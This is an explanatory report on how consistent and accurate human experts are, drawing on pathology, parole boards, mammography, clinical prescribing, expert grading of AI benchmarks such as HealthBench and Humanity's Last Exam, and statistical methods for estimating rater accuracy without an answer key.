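In a study of US pathologists reading breast biopsies, 49 of them read their 60 slides again at least nine months later. The table compares how often pathologists agreed with themselves and with one another.

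| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |

On cases of atypia, pathologists contradicted their own earlier diagnoses almost as often as they contradicted a colleague's. A pathologist who is that inconsistent can't be highly accurate on such cases.

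Self-agreement also limits agreement between experts, because on average a group of experts can't agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose a slide is so borderline that a pathologist would call it atypia 70% of the time and benign the other 30%. Two readings by that pathologist would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A colleague with the same skill and threshold would match the pathologist at the same rate.

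The gap between the two columns therefore measures how much pathologists differ in lasting ways. Different pathologists disagreed on 57% of atypia readings, and the same pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading on 47%. About four-fifths of the disagreement would therefore remain if pathologists had no lasting differences. The share is 70% to 76% for the other three diagnoses, and 73% for the skin pathologists described earlier. Most of the disagreement on these slides is occasion noise, though some of that apparent noise may be lasting change, because a pathologist's habits can shift in nine months.

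Experts agree with their own earlier judgments more often when the question is simpler and they are asked again sooner. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored 15 lung cancer samples for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment, then scored them again the next day. They gave the same answer 95.9% of the time when the cutoff was 1% and 91.4% of the time when it was 50%. They had just been trained in the task, and some may have remembered the samples.

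Outside pathology, the trainee doctors who saw the same case twice, with different actors as the patient, were much less consistent.

### The parole judges

Tiredness may cause occasion noise, and the most famous evidence for this comes from Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who led two parole boards. The judges had an average of 22.5 years' experience. Most rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest on changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment.

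Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. That share fell steadily to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges granted a larger share of requests at the start of a session than at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Granting a request seemed to take more effort. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long. The pattern remained after they adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation program to go to.

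### Could the order of cases explain it?

This conclusion holds only if the cases at the end of a session were no weaker than those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was effectively random because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the judge chose when to end a session without knowing the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in a 2011 reply. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts that they interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but didn't report whether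 it was as large.

Glöckner then showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. He simulated one who hears cases in random order but won't start a case that seems likely to run past the break. Of every 100 cases, about 36 deserve a favorable ruling and 64 don't. When five minutes remain before the break, only 12% of the favorable cases (about 4) are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones (about 29), so the judge grants only about 13% of the requests heard in that slot. The longer cases wait until after the break, which raises the share of favorable rulings at the start of the next session.

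The simulation doesn't prove that this happened. It depends on the judge or a clerk guessing roughly how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed that guess, the decline appeared only if he also copied two features of the original data: successive rulings tended to be alike, and the researchers had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session.

The decline is also probably too large for fatigue to explain most of it. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. In an experiment repeated by 23 laboratories with 2,142 people, mental depletion had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Judges may get more tired in court than volunteers do in a laboratory, but probably not nearly 50 times as much. Fatigue could still account for a small part of the decline.

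Even if the whole decline were real, it would show that the judges' threshold for granting parole had changed. Nobody knows which prisoners deserved parole, so the data can't show whether the judges were more accurate before or after lunch.

### Reading mammograms for hours

Breast screening in England allows a better test, because later tests show which women had cancer. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016) randomly assigned batches so that the two readers worked through them in either the same order or opposite orders. If readers miss more cancers as they tire, opposite orders should help, because one reader will be fresh for the cases that the other reaches last.

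In the trial, which had 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women, the order of the cases made no difference to cancer detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers went through a batch in opposite orders, and in 0.87% when they used the same order. Individual readers were also about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for tiredness to set in.

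*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, a later analysis of the same trial by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, covers longer sessions, in which readers examined up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading 200 cases took most of them over two hours.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
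| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on. Their sensitivity didn't change significantly, but the results don't rule out a small loss. The best estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by about 8% over 200 cases, and the confidence interval allows a fall of about 21%. Screening found 81% of the cancers in this study, so an 8% fall in the odds would mean missing one or two more cancers in every 100, and a 21% fall would mean missing about four more.

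Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change mainly to readers becoming less willing to recall women, rather than getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If readers start out recalling women with only the faintest signs of cancer, a somewhat stricter threshold prevents many false alarms while missing few additional cancers.

The same shift may do more harm elsewhere. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, while cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000. That is one fewer cancer found for every 50 false alarms avoided. The Norwegian figures are less certain, because radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

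### Workload and being rushed

By the end of a long session, the English readers spent about 25% less time on each case without a clear loss of sensitivity. But they set their own pace, so they could slow down for a difficult case or stop when tired, which a reader with a deadline can't always do. In Norway, where radiologists spent less time on each case, faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers found.

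Late appointments are a better sign that a doctor is rushed. University of Minnesota's *Physicians more likely to prescribe opioids later in the day* describes a study of US patients who saw a primary care doctor about a new painful condition and hadn't used opioids in the past year. Doctors were modestly more likely to prescribe opioids when the appointment started late. Earlier patients usually cause the delay, so patients seen late probably weren't in more pain. Doctors also prescribed more opioids as the day went on, but other pain treatments didn't follow these patterns.

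Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings can be checked against the actual earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 such forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Tiredness or haste could explain this, but analysts can also choose the order of their forecasts, and may leave the companies they know least about until last.

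### The time of day

Studies of the time of day are more common and harder to interpret. One of the best known is about antibiotics for coughs, colds and similar infections, which often don't need them. According to HealthDay's *Docs More Likely to Prescribe Unneeded Antibiotics Later in Day* (2014), Jeffrey Linder and his colleagues studied 21,867 visits and found that about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a clinic session than at the beginning.

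Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe antibiotics in the fourth hour than in the first, which sounds like a larger effect. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 44% of cases overall, so a 26% increase in the rate would be more than ten percentage points. The 26% is probably an increase in the odds, which would mean a rise of five or six points and fit HealthDay's figure.

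A much larger study did not find this pattern. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. Neither antibiotic prescriptions for similar infections nor X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend over the day. But doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., and they sent more patients to the emergency department around noon and late in the afternoon.

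Gutman and colleagues interpret these changes as signs of decision fatigue, but the mix of patients may also have changed. Soldiers who wake up ill probably come to the clinic early in the morning. A doctor about to close for the day also has less time to observe a worrying patient, and so has more reason to send them to hospital.

### A test planned in advance

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that researchers who have already seen a trend over the day can almost always explain it as fatigue. Some of the same researchers had earlier reported that orthopedic surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a shift and 20% of the last. For the 2025 study, the team fixed its predictions and methods before it had access to the data.

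One study examined a Swedish medical helpline where specialist nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and the second for 0.6. The phone system gave both groups calls from the same queue in no deliberate order, so their patients should have been alike.

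The tired nurses' ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher than the fresh nurses', with a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.10. The tired nurses were also about as likely as the fresh ones to give their own usual rating for that type of call. In a second comparison, nurses nearing a break after a run of calls gave slightly lower ratings than just after the break, the opposite of the prediction.

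Comparing calls by time of day alone would have suggested a much larger effect. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because the callers differ, since people may ring the helpline in the evening because their usual clinic has closed. Their test can't rule out that exhaustion affects judgment after a much longer shift, or in work without the decision-support software these nurses used.

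### Is fatigue or the choice of expert more important?

In the Swedish data, differences between nurses accounted for 5.6% of the variation in urgency ratings during the overlap between shifts. If the nurses' average ratings follow a bell curve, two nurses picked at random would typically differ by about 0.27 standard deviations, around five times the estimated effect of six extra hours at work. Even at the top of its plausible range, the effect of fatigue would be less than half that gap.

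The evidence from the army clinics is less clear. The next table shows, in percentage points, the gap between the highest and lowest rates across four times of day and the gap between civilian and military doctors.

| Decision | Gap between times of day | Gap between civilian and military doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for respiratory infections | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| X-rays for back pain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
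| Emergency referrals | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Exemptions from duties | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Sick leave | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The time of day seems to matter more for three of the five decisions. But the first column also includes any differences between morning and afternoon patients, and the second compares only the averages of two large groups of doctors. Individual doctors within each group almost certainly differ more than the averages do.

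In breast screening, time on task affects readers' threshold for recalling women more than it affects how many cancers they miss. English readers recalled women 1.4 times as often at the start of a session as after 200 cases. The ratio is about the same between US radiologists at the 90th and 10th percentiles of how readily they diagnosed pneumonia. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reader's threshold can move a good deal within one session.

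Ordinary fatigue is too weak to explain why pathologists so often contradict themselves. An effect as small as the Swedish one would change only about 2 in every 100 yes-or-no judgments, even if the expert was evenly torn on every case. Pathologists changed 16 in every 100 DCIS diagnoses and 47 in every 100 atypia diagnoses when they saw the same slides again. Other passing influences may contribute, such as the shocking case that made some bail judges stricter for several shifts. Employers may be unable to prevent much of the inconsistency, because a borderline slide can look slightly different each time an expert examines it. More breaks would do little about that, but a second, independent reading of borderline cases would at least reveal some of the inconsistent diagnoses.

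## How reliable are experts when they grade AI output?

Experts do three main jobs for AI developers: they write reference answers, grade a model's responses against a list of criteria, and compare two pieces of work to choose the better one. A mistake in a reference answer does the most damage because it affects the score of every model tested on that question. Researchers have measured how often experts agree when they grade and compare, and they have checked some reference answers for errors.

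### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well AI models respond to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for the benchmark. In each judgment, a physician decided whether one response met one criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, 94% of which had exactly two graders.

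The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed least about whether a response expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19%), more about emergency referrals (26%), and most about whether a response asked for missing context (30%).

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. That can't be a plain agreement rate for the same judgments, because a disagreement rate of 19% to 30% means the physicians agreed 70% to 81% of the time. OpenAI's range is probably macro F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "met" is much more common. By that measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject.

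Kappa can be estimated from two other published figures. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed 22% of the time, and physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. By chance alone, both would say "met" in 59% of cases (0.77²) and "not met" in 5% (0.23²), for a total of 64.6% before rounding:

kappa = (0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38

This is slightly lower than the 0.42 for pathologists classifying difficult skin biopsies. Both physicians said "not met" in about 12% of cases and disagreed in 22%, so when one physician failed a response, the other failed it only 52% of the time. A developer who relies on one physician to catch faulty responses will therefore get a rather different list than another physician would give.

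OpenAI also used its GPT-4.1 model as an automated grader. It scored 0.71 on macro F1 against the physicians, and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Because the physicians' judgments were the reference answers, the score can't show whether the model or the physicians graded more accurately.

### Lenient graders and accurate graders

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the judgments and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistency that depends on the case (pattern noise) or the moment (occasion noise).

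That overstates the noise. The statistical model had no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses. A physician who correctly passes a good response and fails a bad one adds to it. Kappa can be used to roughly separate these differences from noise, because a kappa of 0.38 means that graders of the same case share about 38% of the variation. Subtracting the 16% that comes from criteria leaves about 22% for real differences between responses, or at least differences that physicians agree on.

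| Source of variation in the judgments | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 16% |
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2% |
| Physicians agree that some responses are better than others | 22% |
| Physicians disagree about particular cases | 60% |

The last row combines pattern noise and occasion noise, since no physician graded the same case twice.

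The 2% measures only how much physicians differ in leniency, or how often each one says "met" overall. Equally lenient physicians can still differ in accuracy, so the low figure doesn't mean that it hardly matters which physician does the grading. Suppose two physicians both pass 77% of responses, which is also the share that deserve to pass. One is right every time, while the other picks which responses to pass at random and is right 65% of the time. The physician share would be zero because they are equally lenient. The reanalysis had no independent reference answers, so it can't measure how much physicians differ in accuracy.

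Removing the harshest and most lenient graders would do very little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, which seems to conflict with the evidence that physicians are often less accurate outside it. But the test was weak. The data didn't include the physicians' specialties, so they used an AI model to label each case with a specialty and assumed that physicians belonged to the one they graded most often. On average, that specialty made up only 42% of a physician's cases. They acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy.

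### Questions with missing information

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the health questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where medicine has no clear answer. When the question was ambiguous or left out important information, they disagreed on 28.0%.

Across all the labelled cases, graders disagreed 19% of the time. If the unclear questions had caused no more disagreement than the others, the rate would have been about 13%, almost a third lower. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure measures how well the labels predict whether graders will split on a particular case, and it understates the problem.

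Adding the missing details might not achieve all of that, since unclear questions may also be harder in other ways. Patients leave out information too, so an overseer who checks a medical chatbot's actual conversations will often have to judge answers to incomplete questions.

### Comparing finished work

Experts who compare longer pieces of work seem to agree about as much. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional. They spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, so haste is unlikely to explain most of their disagreements.

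Patwardhan and colleagues gave each comparison a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a tie counts as half agreement with a vote for either side. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

They did not report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, because they considered it less suitable for scores with three ordered values. Under their definition of agreement, two graders who ignored the work and chose independently, but with the same overall preferences, would agree at least 50% of the time. The observed agreement was 0.708, so agreement beyond chance is at most (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42. The true figure is probably lower, because the weaker models usually lost, and graders who nearly always prefer the professional's work will often agree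 by chance.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost its comparison with a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, the expert rated it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Many of the comparisons were therefore between two usable pieces of work, and choosing the wrong one does less harm than approving something dangerous.

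More recent results are similar. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a set of medical tests for AI models published in 2026, in which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.43. They describe this as much higher than their own 2.4%, but the 0.43 is the share of variation that comes from the answers, while the 2.4% is the share that comes from the physicians. The 0.43 should instead be compared with the kappa of 0.38, which is close to it. The scientists who rated human and AI reviewers' criticisms of papers had similar trouble agreeing on which ones were significant.

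### Errors in an exam written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote to test AI models. Each is supposed to have one clear, verifiable answer. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, judging by published research.

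The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only about five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as a noble gas.

The exam's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues, then ran their own checks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports lower figures, which depend on how they counted objections.

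| Check | Questions | Answers in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | 29% |
| Makers, counting any expert's objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Makers, after several experts had reviewed the question | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% |
| Makers, after auditors and authors had discussed the objections | All subjects | 15.4% |

Random error could explain the gap between the first two rows, so the main dispute is about what should happen after an expert objects. Phan and colleagues argue that one dissenter isn't enough, because reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the official answer. Some questions also draw on their authors' own experiments, which an outsider can't easily look up.

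This is a good reason not to treat all of FutureHouse's 29% as errors. But an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor reference answer even if it is right. The 18% isn't a reliable error rate either, since reviewers can all miss the same mistake.

### How the exam's rules let errors through

The makers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. A question qualified only if several leading AI models failed it, so contributors had a strong incentive to write questions that models would get "wrong".

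A question can easily pass the automated check because its official answer is wrong, even if the contributor made an honest mistake. When a model gives the correct answer, the check marks it as a failure and lets the question through. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Suppose that only 5% of the attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models never matched it. All 3,500 of those questions would have passed, making up 27% of the questions that reached human reviewers. Contributors could therefore be right 95% of the time and still produce an exam with many errors.

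The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields, so they were in a good position to remove the errors. But Phan and colleagues say that reviewers didn't have to verify each solution fully, and The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes per question. That is seldom enough time to solve a very hard question, though it may be enough to notice a vague one. The makers later offered rewards for finding errors, so some of the checking took place after the exam's release.

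### Checking the whole exam again

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba have since re-examined all 2,500 questions. They had outside specialists assess each question, answer and explanation. They also had several AI models attempt each question eight times, to find cases where the models consistently disagreed with the official answer. The team's own experts made the final decisions.

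The team approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The official answers to the other 73% weren't necessarily all wrong. Some revisions may have fixed only the wording or the explanation, and the team marked a question as uncertain whenever it lacked the expertise to settle it.

The models' scores are a better guide to how many errors were serious. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam. That is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the makers' 15.4%, but the calculation is rough and counts faulty wording as well as wrong answers.

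The revised answers also carry a risk of circularity, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest corrections. Some revised answers may therefore be ones that models tend to give, whether or not they are right. The researchers reduced this risk by having two expert teams propose corrections independently and leaving the final choice to people.

### When the model's answer exposes the expert's mistake

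Experts can make mistakes in reference answers even without prizes or rushed reviews. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they already knew the material. The organisers also accepted problems that AI could solve, so contributors had no incentive to look for questions that AI would get wrong.

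OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run code. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected them, Astra's answers all proved right. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions had errors, but even three would be 6% of the set.

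The physicists could recognise these errors because each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess. If an expert and a model independently reach the same long number, both are almost certainly right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the only choices are "met" and "not met". Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, though, so an expert and Astra could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

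Only one of the model's apparent failures remained after the corrections, so most of the apparent mistakes had been the experts'. The remaining problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the official solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

This will become more common as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems, an expert's solution is right on 94%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 8% of problems, and the model will be right in about three-quarters of those disagreements. If an overseer assumes the model is wrong whenever the two disagree, most of the answers the overseer rejects will be correct. A physicist can guard against this by redoing the calculation, but a physician who disagrees with a model's medical advice often has no comparable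 way to check.

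## How can each expert's accuracy be estimated?

If credentials, confidence and years of practice are weak guides to accuracy, an employer has to measure it. The most direct way is to mix cases with known answers, called gold items, into an expert's work and count how many the expert gets right. Cooke's calibration questions similarly use known answers to check the ranges experts state. Without known answers, an employer can estimate accuracy from how often experts agree, but only under assumptions that they often violate.

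### How many gold items a test needs

Suppose an employer wants raters who are right 90% of the time and wants to reject those who are right 80% of the time. The employer accepts a 5% chance of passing an 80% rater and a 20% chance of failing a 90% rater. The test then needs about 80 items:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 83

A standard bell curve has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. To pass, a rater would need to get at least 73 of the 83 items right. If each item took an hour, as the comparisons in GDPval did, the test would take each rater about two working weeks. Distinguishing a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time would take about 280 items.

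Shorter tests give very imprecise estimates of accuracy. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, compare a worker who gets 1 of 3 tasks wrong with one who gets 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one in three, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 79% for the first and from 19% to 51% for the second. Longer tests are more precise, but as *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* points out, time spent on gold items leaves less time for the items whose answers the employer wants.

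### What can go wrong with gold items

Some gold items are too easy to separate strong raters from weak ones. If everyone gets half of the items right, the test has to be twice as long to be as informative. Leaked answers are a bigger problem because they inflate scores. A rater who is normally right 80% of the time but has seen the answers to half the items will score about 90%.

Gold items can also differ from the real work. Accuracy on common lymphomas is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones, and a radiologist may be more cautious in a test than in a clinic. Raters may try harder on items they recognise as gold, and a test given only at the start can miss a later drop in effort. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that giving annotators test questions with feedback both before and during the work kept quality higher than doing either alone,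 and that adding warnings and bonuses helped further.

The answer key can also be wrong. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because doing so biases everyone else's estimated error rates. Suppose the senior clinician is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. A colleague who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes will match the clinician 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A colleague who is right on 80% of cases, also with unrelated mistakes, will match 74% of the time. The gap between the two colleagues shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the employer now needs about 170 items to tell them apart.

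### Correcting a short test for luck

A rater who comes first on a short test was probably lucky as well as good. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the group's average:

estimated accuracy = group average + *r* × (score − group average)

*r* = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance due to luck)

The breast pathologists described earlier averaged 75%, and their true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The variance in a score due to luck is roughly 0.75 × 0.25 / *n*, where *n* is the number of cases. The table shows the best estimate of true accuracy for a pathologist from that group who scores 85%.

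| Cases in the test | *r* | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 78% |
| 60 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 240 | 0.82 | 83% |

The group's average counts for as much as about 50 of the pathologist's own answers. Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if everyone takes the same test, but it can when some people have answered more items than others. A pathologist who gets 9 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of about 77%, while one who gets 88 out of 100 right has a lower raw score but an estimated accuracy of about 84%.

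The formula works only if the rater belongs to the group. If a few of the pathologists are breast specialists, moving their scores towards the average of all pathologists will underrate them. Their scores should move towards the average of breast specialists instead, if there are enough specialists to make that average reliable.

### Three raters and no answer key

Three raters are enough to estimate each one's accuracy without knowing the right answers, if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose raters A, B and C answer the same yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that the right answer is yes as often as no, that each rater is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes, and that one rater's errors don't depend on another's.

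Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Each factor is one rater's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right.

| Pair | Agreement | Doubled, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
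| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

The last column gives the product of each pair's edges. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only A's edge, squared:

(A's edge)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. B's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so B's accuracy is 80%. C's edge is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so C's accuracy is 70%.

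The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case A would be right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. They would agree exactly as often, so we can't tell from agreement rates alone which set of accuracies is correct, and we have to assume that most raters do better than chance. We also need at least three raters, because two give us only one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies.

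*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a more general version that also works when one answer is more common or a rater makes one kind of error more often. It ranks raters by the average of their sensitivity and specificity. To estimate one rater's accuracy in a larger group, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) divides the other raters into pairs, applies the three-rater method to that rater and each pair, and combines the results.

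With 100 cases, the standard error on A's accuracy would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 if the answers were known. The method would therefore need about seven times as many cases to match the precision of a gold test, although these can be part of the raters' ordinary work. Joglekar and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets, including students' grades for one another's coursework. Raters made more errors on hard tasks, so their errors weren't independent. At the confidence levels an employer would normally use, the intervals still contained the actual error rate about as often as they should have, or more often.

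### Separate error rates for each kind of case

Most expert judgments involve more than two possible answers, and experts make some kinds of mistakes more often than other kinds. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, accounted for both with a method designed for patient records. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible answer when a particular answer is correct.

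Ipeirotis (2011), in a talk on crowdsourcing, shows why this is more useful than a single accuracy figure. One worker classified websites as G (suitable for everyone) or X (adult), with these estimated results:

| True rating | Worker answered G | Worker answered X |
|---|---|---|
| G | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| X | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The worker called almost everything G, so a high accuracy score would show only that most of the sites were G.

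To fill in these tables without an answer key, Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the right answers, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current answers as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
2. Use those error rates to work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.

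It repeats the steps until the results stop changing. In symbols, let θ(*j*, *k*, *l*) be the chance that rater *j* answers *l* when the truth is *k*, and let π(*k*) be the share of cases whose true answer is *k*. The answers are probabilities, where P(*i*, *k*) is the current probability that the truth for case *i* is *k*. The first step, called the M-step, is:

θ(*j*, *k*, *l*) = sum of P(*i*, *k*) over the cases *j* called *l* / sum of P(*i*, *k*) over all the cases *j* judged

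π(*k*) = average of P(*i*, *k*) over all cases

The second, called the E-step, multiplies together the chances of the answers that the raters gave:

P(*i*, *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × product of θ(*j*, *k*, *j*'s answer on case *i*) over all raters *j*

The symbol ∝ means that each case's probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example judge a new case, and A answers yes while B and C answer no. If the truth is yes, the chance of those answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of yes is therefore 49%, so A's vote counts almost as much as the other two combined. In the next M-step, the case counts as 0.49 of a yes and 0.51 of a no in each rater's record.

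Parisi and colleagues point out that the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", often stops at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A good initial guess makes this less likely.

The algorithm also needs a lot of data. To sort skin biopsies into five treatment classes, it would have to estimate 20 separate error rates for each pathologist, and each pathologist in the skin study read only 48 biopsies. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the standard algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software uses a form of shrinkage instead. By default, it treats each rater as if they had already rated about eight cases of each kind and got 60% of them right. A rater who is right on all ten cases of one kind would then have an estimated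 accuracy of about 82% on that kind, rather than 100%. The paper also describes a version that estimates from the data how similar the raters are, which generally improves predictions.

### Allowing for difficult cases

Dawid and Skene's model treats all cases with the same true answer as equally hard. A specialist who gets the most difficult referrals will therefore look worse than a colleague with routine ones. Variation in difficulty also makes the raters as a group look more accurate than they are. Suppose three equally good raters are always right on the easy half of the cases and right 60% of the time on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Any two of them will agree on 76% of cases, and the three-rater formula will give an estimated accuracy of 86%.

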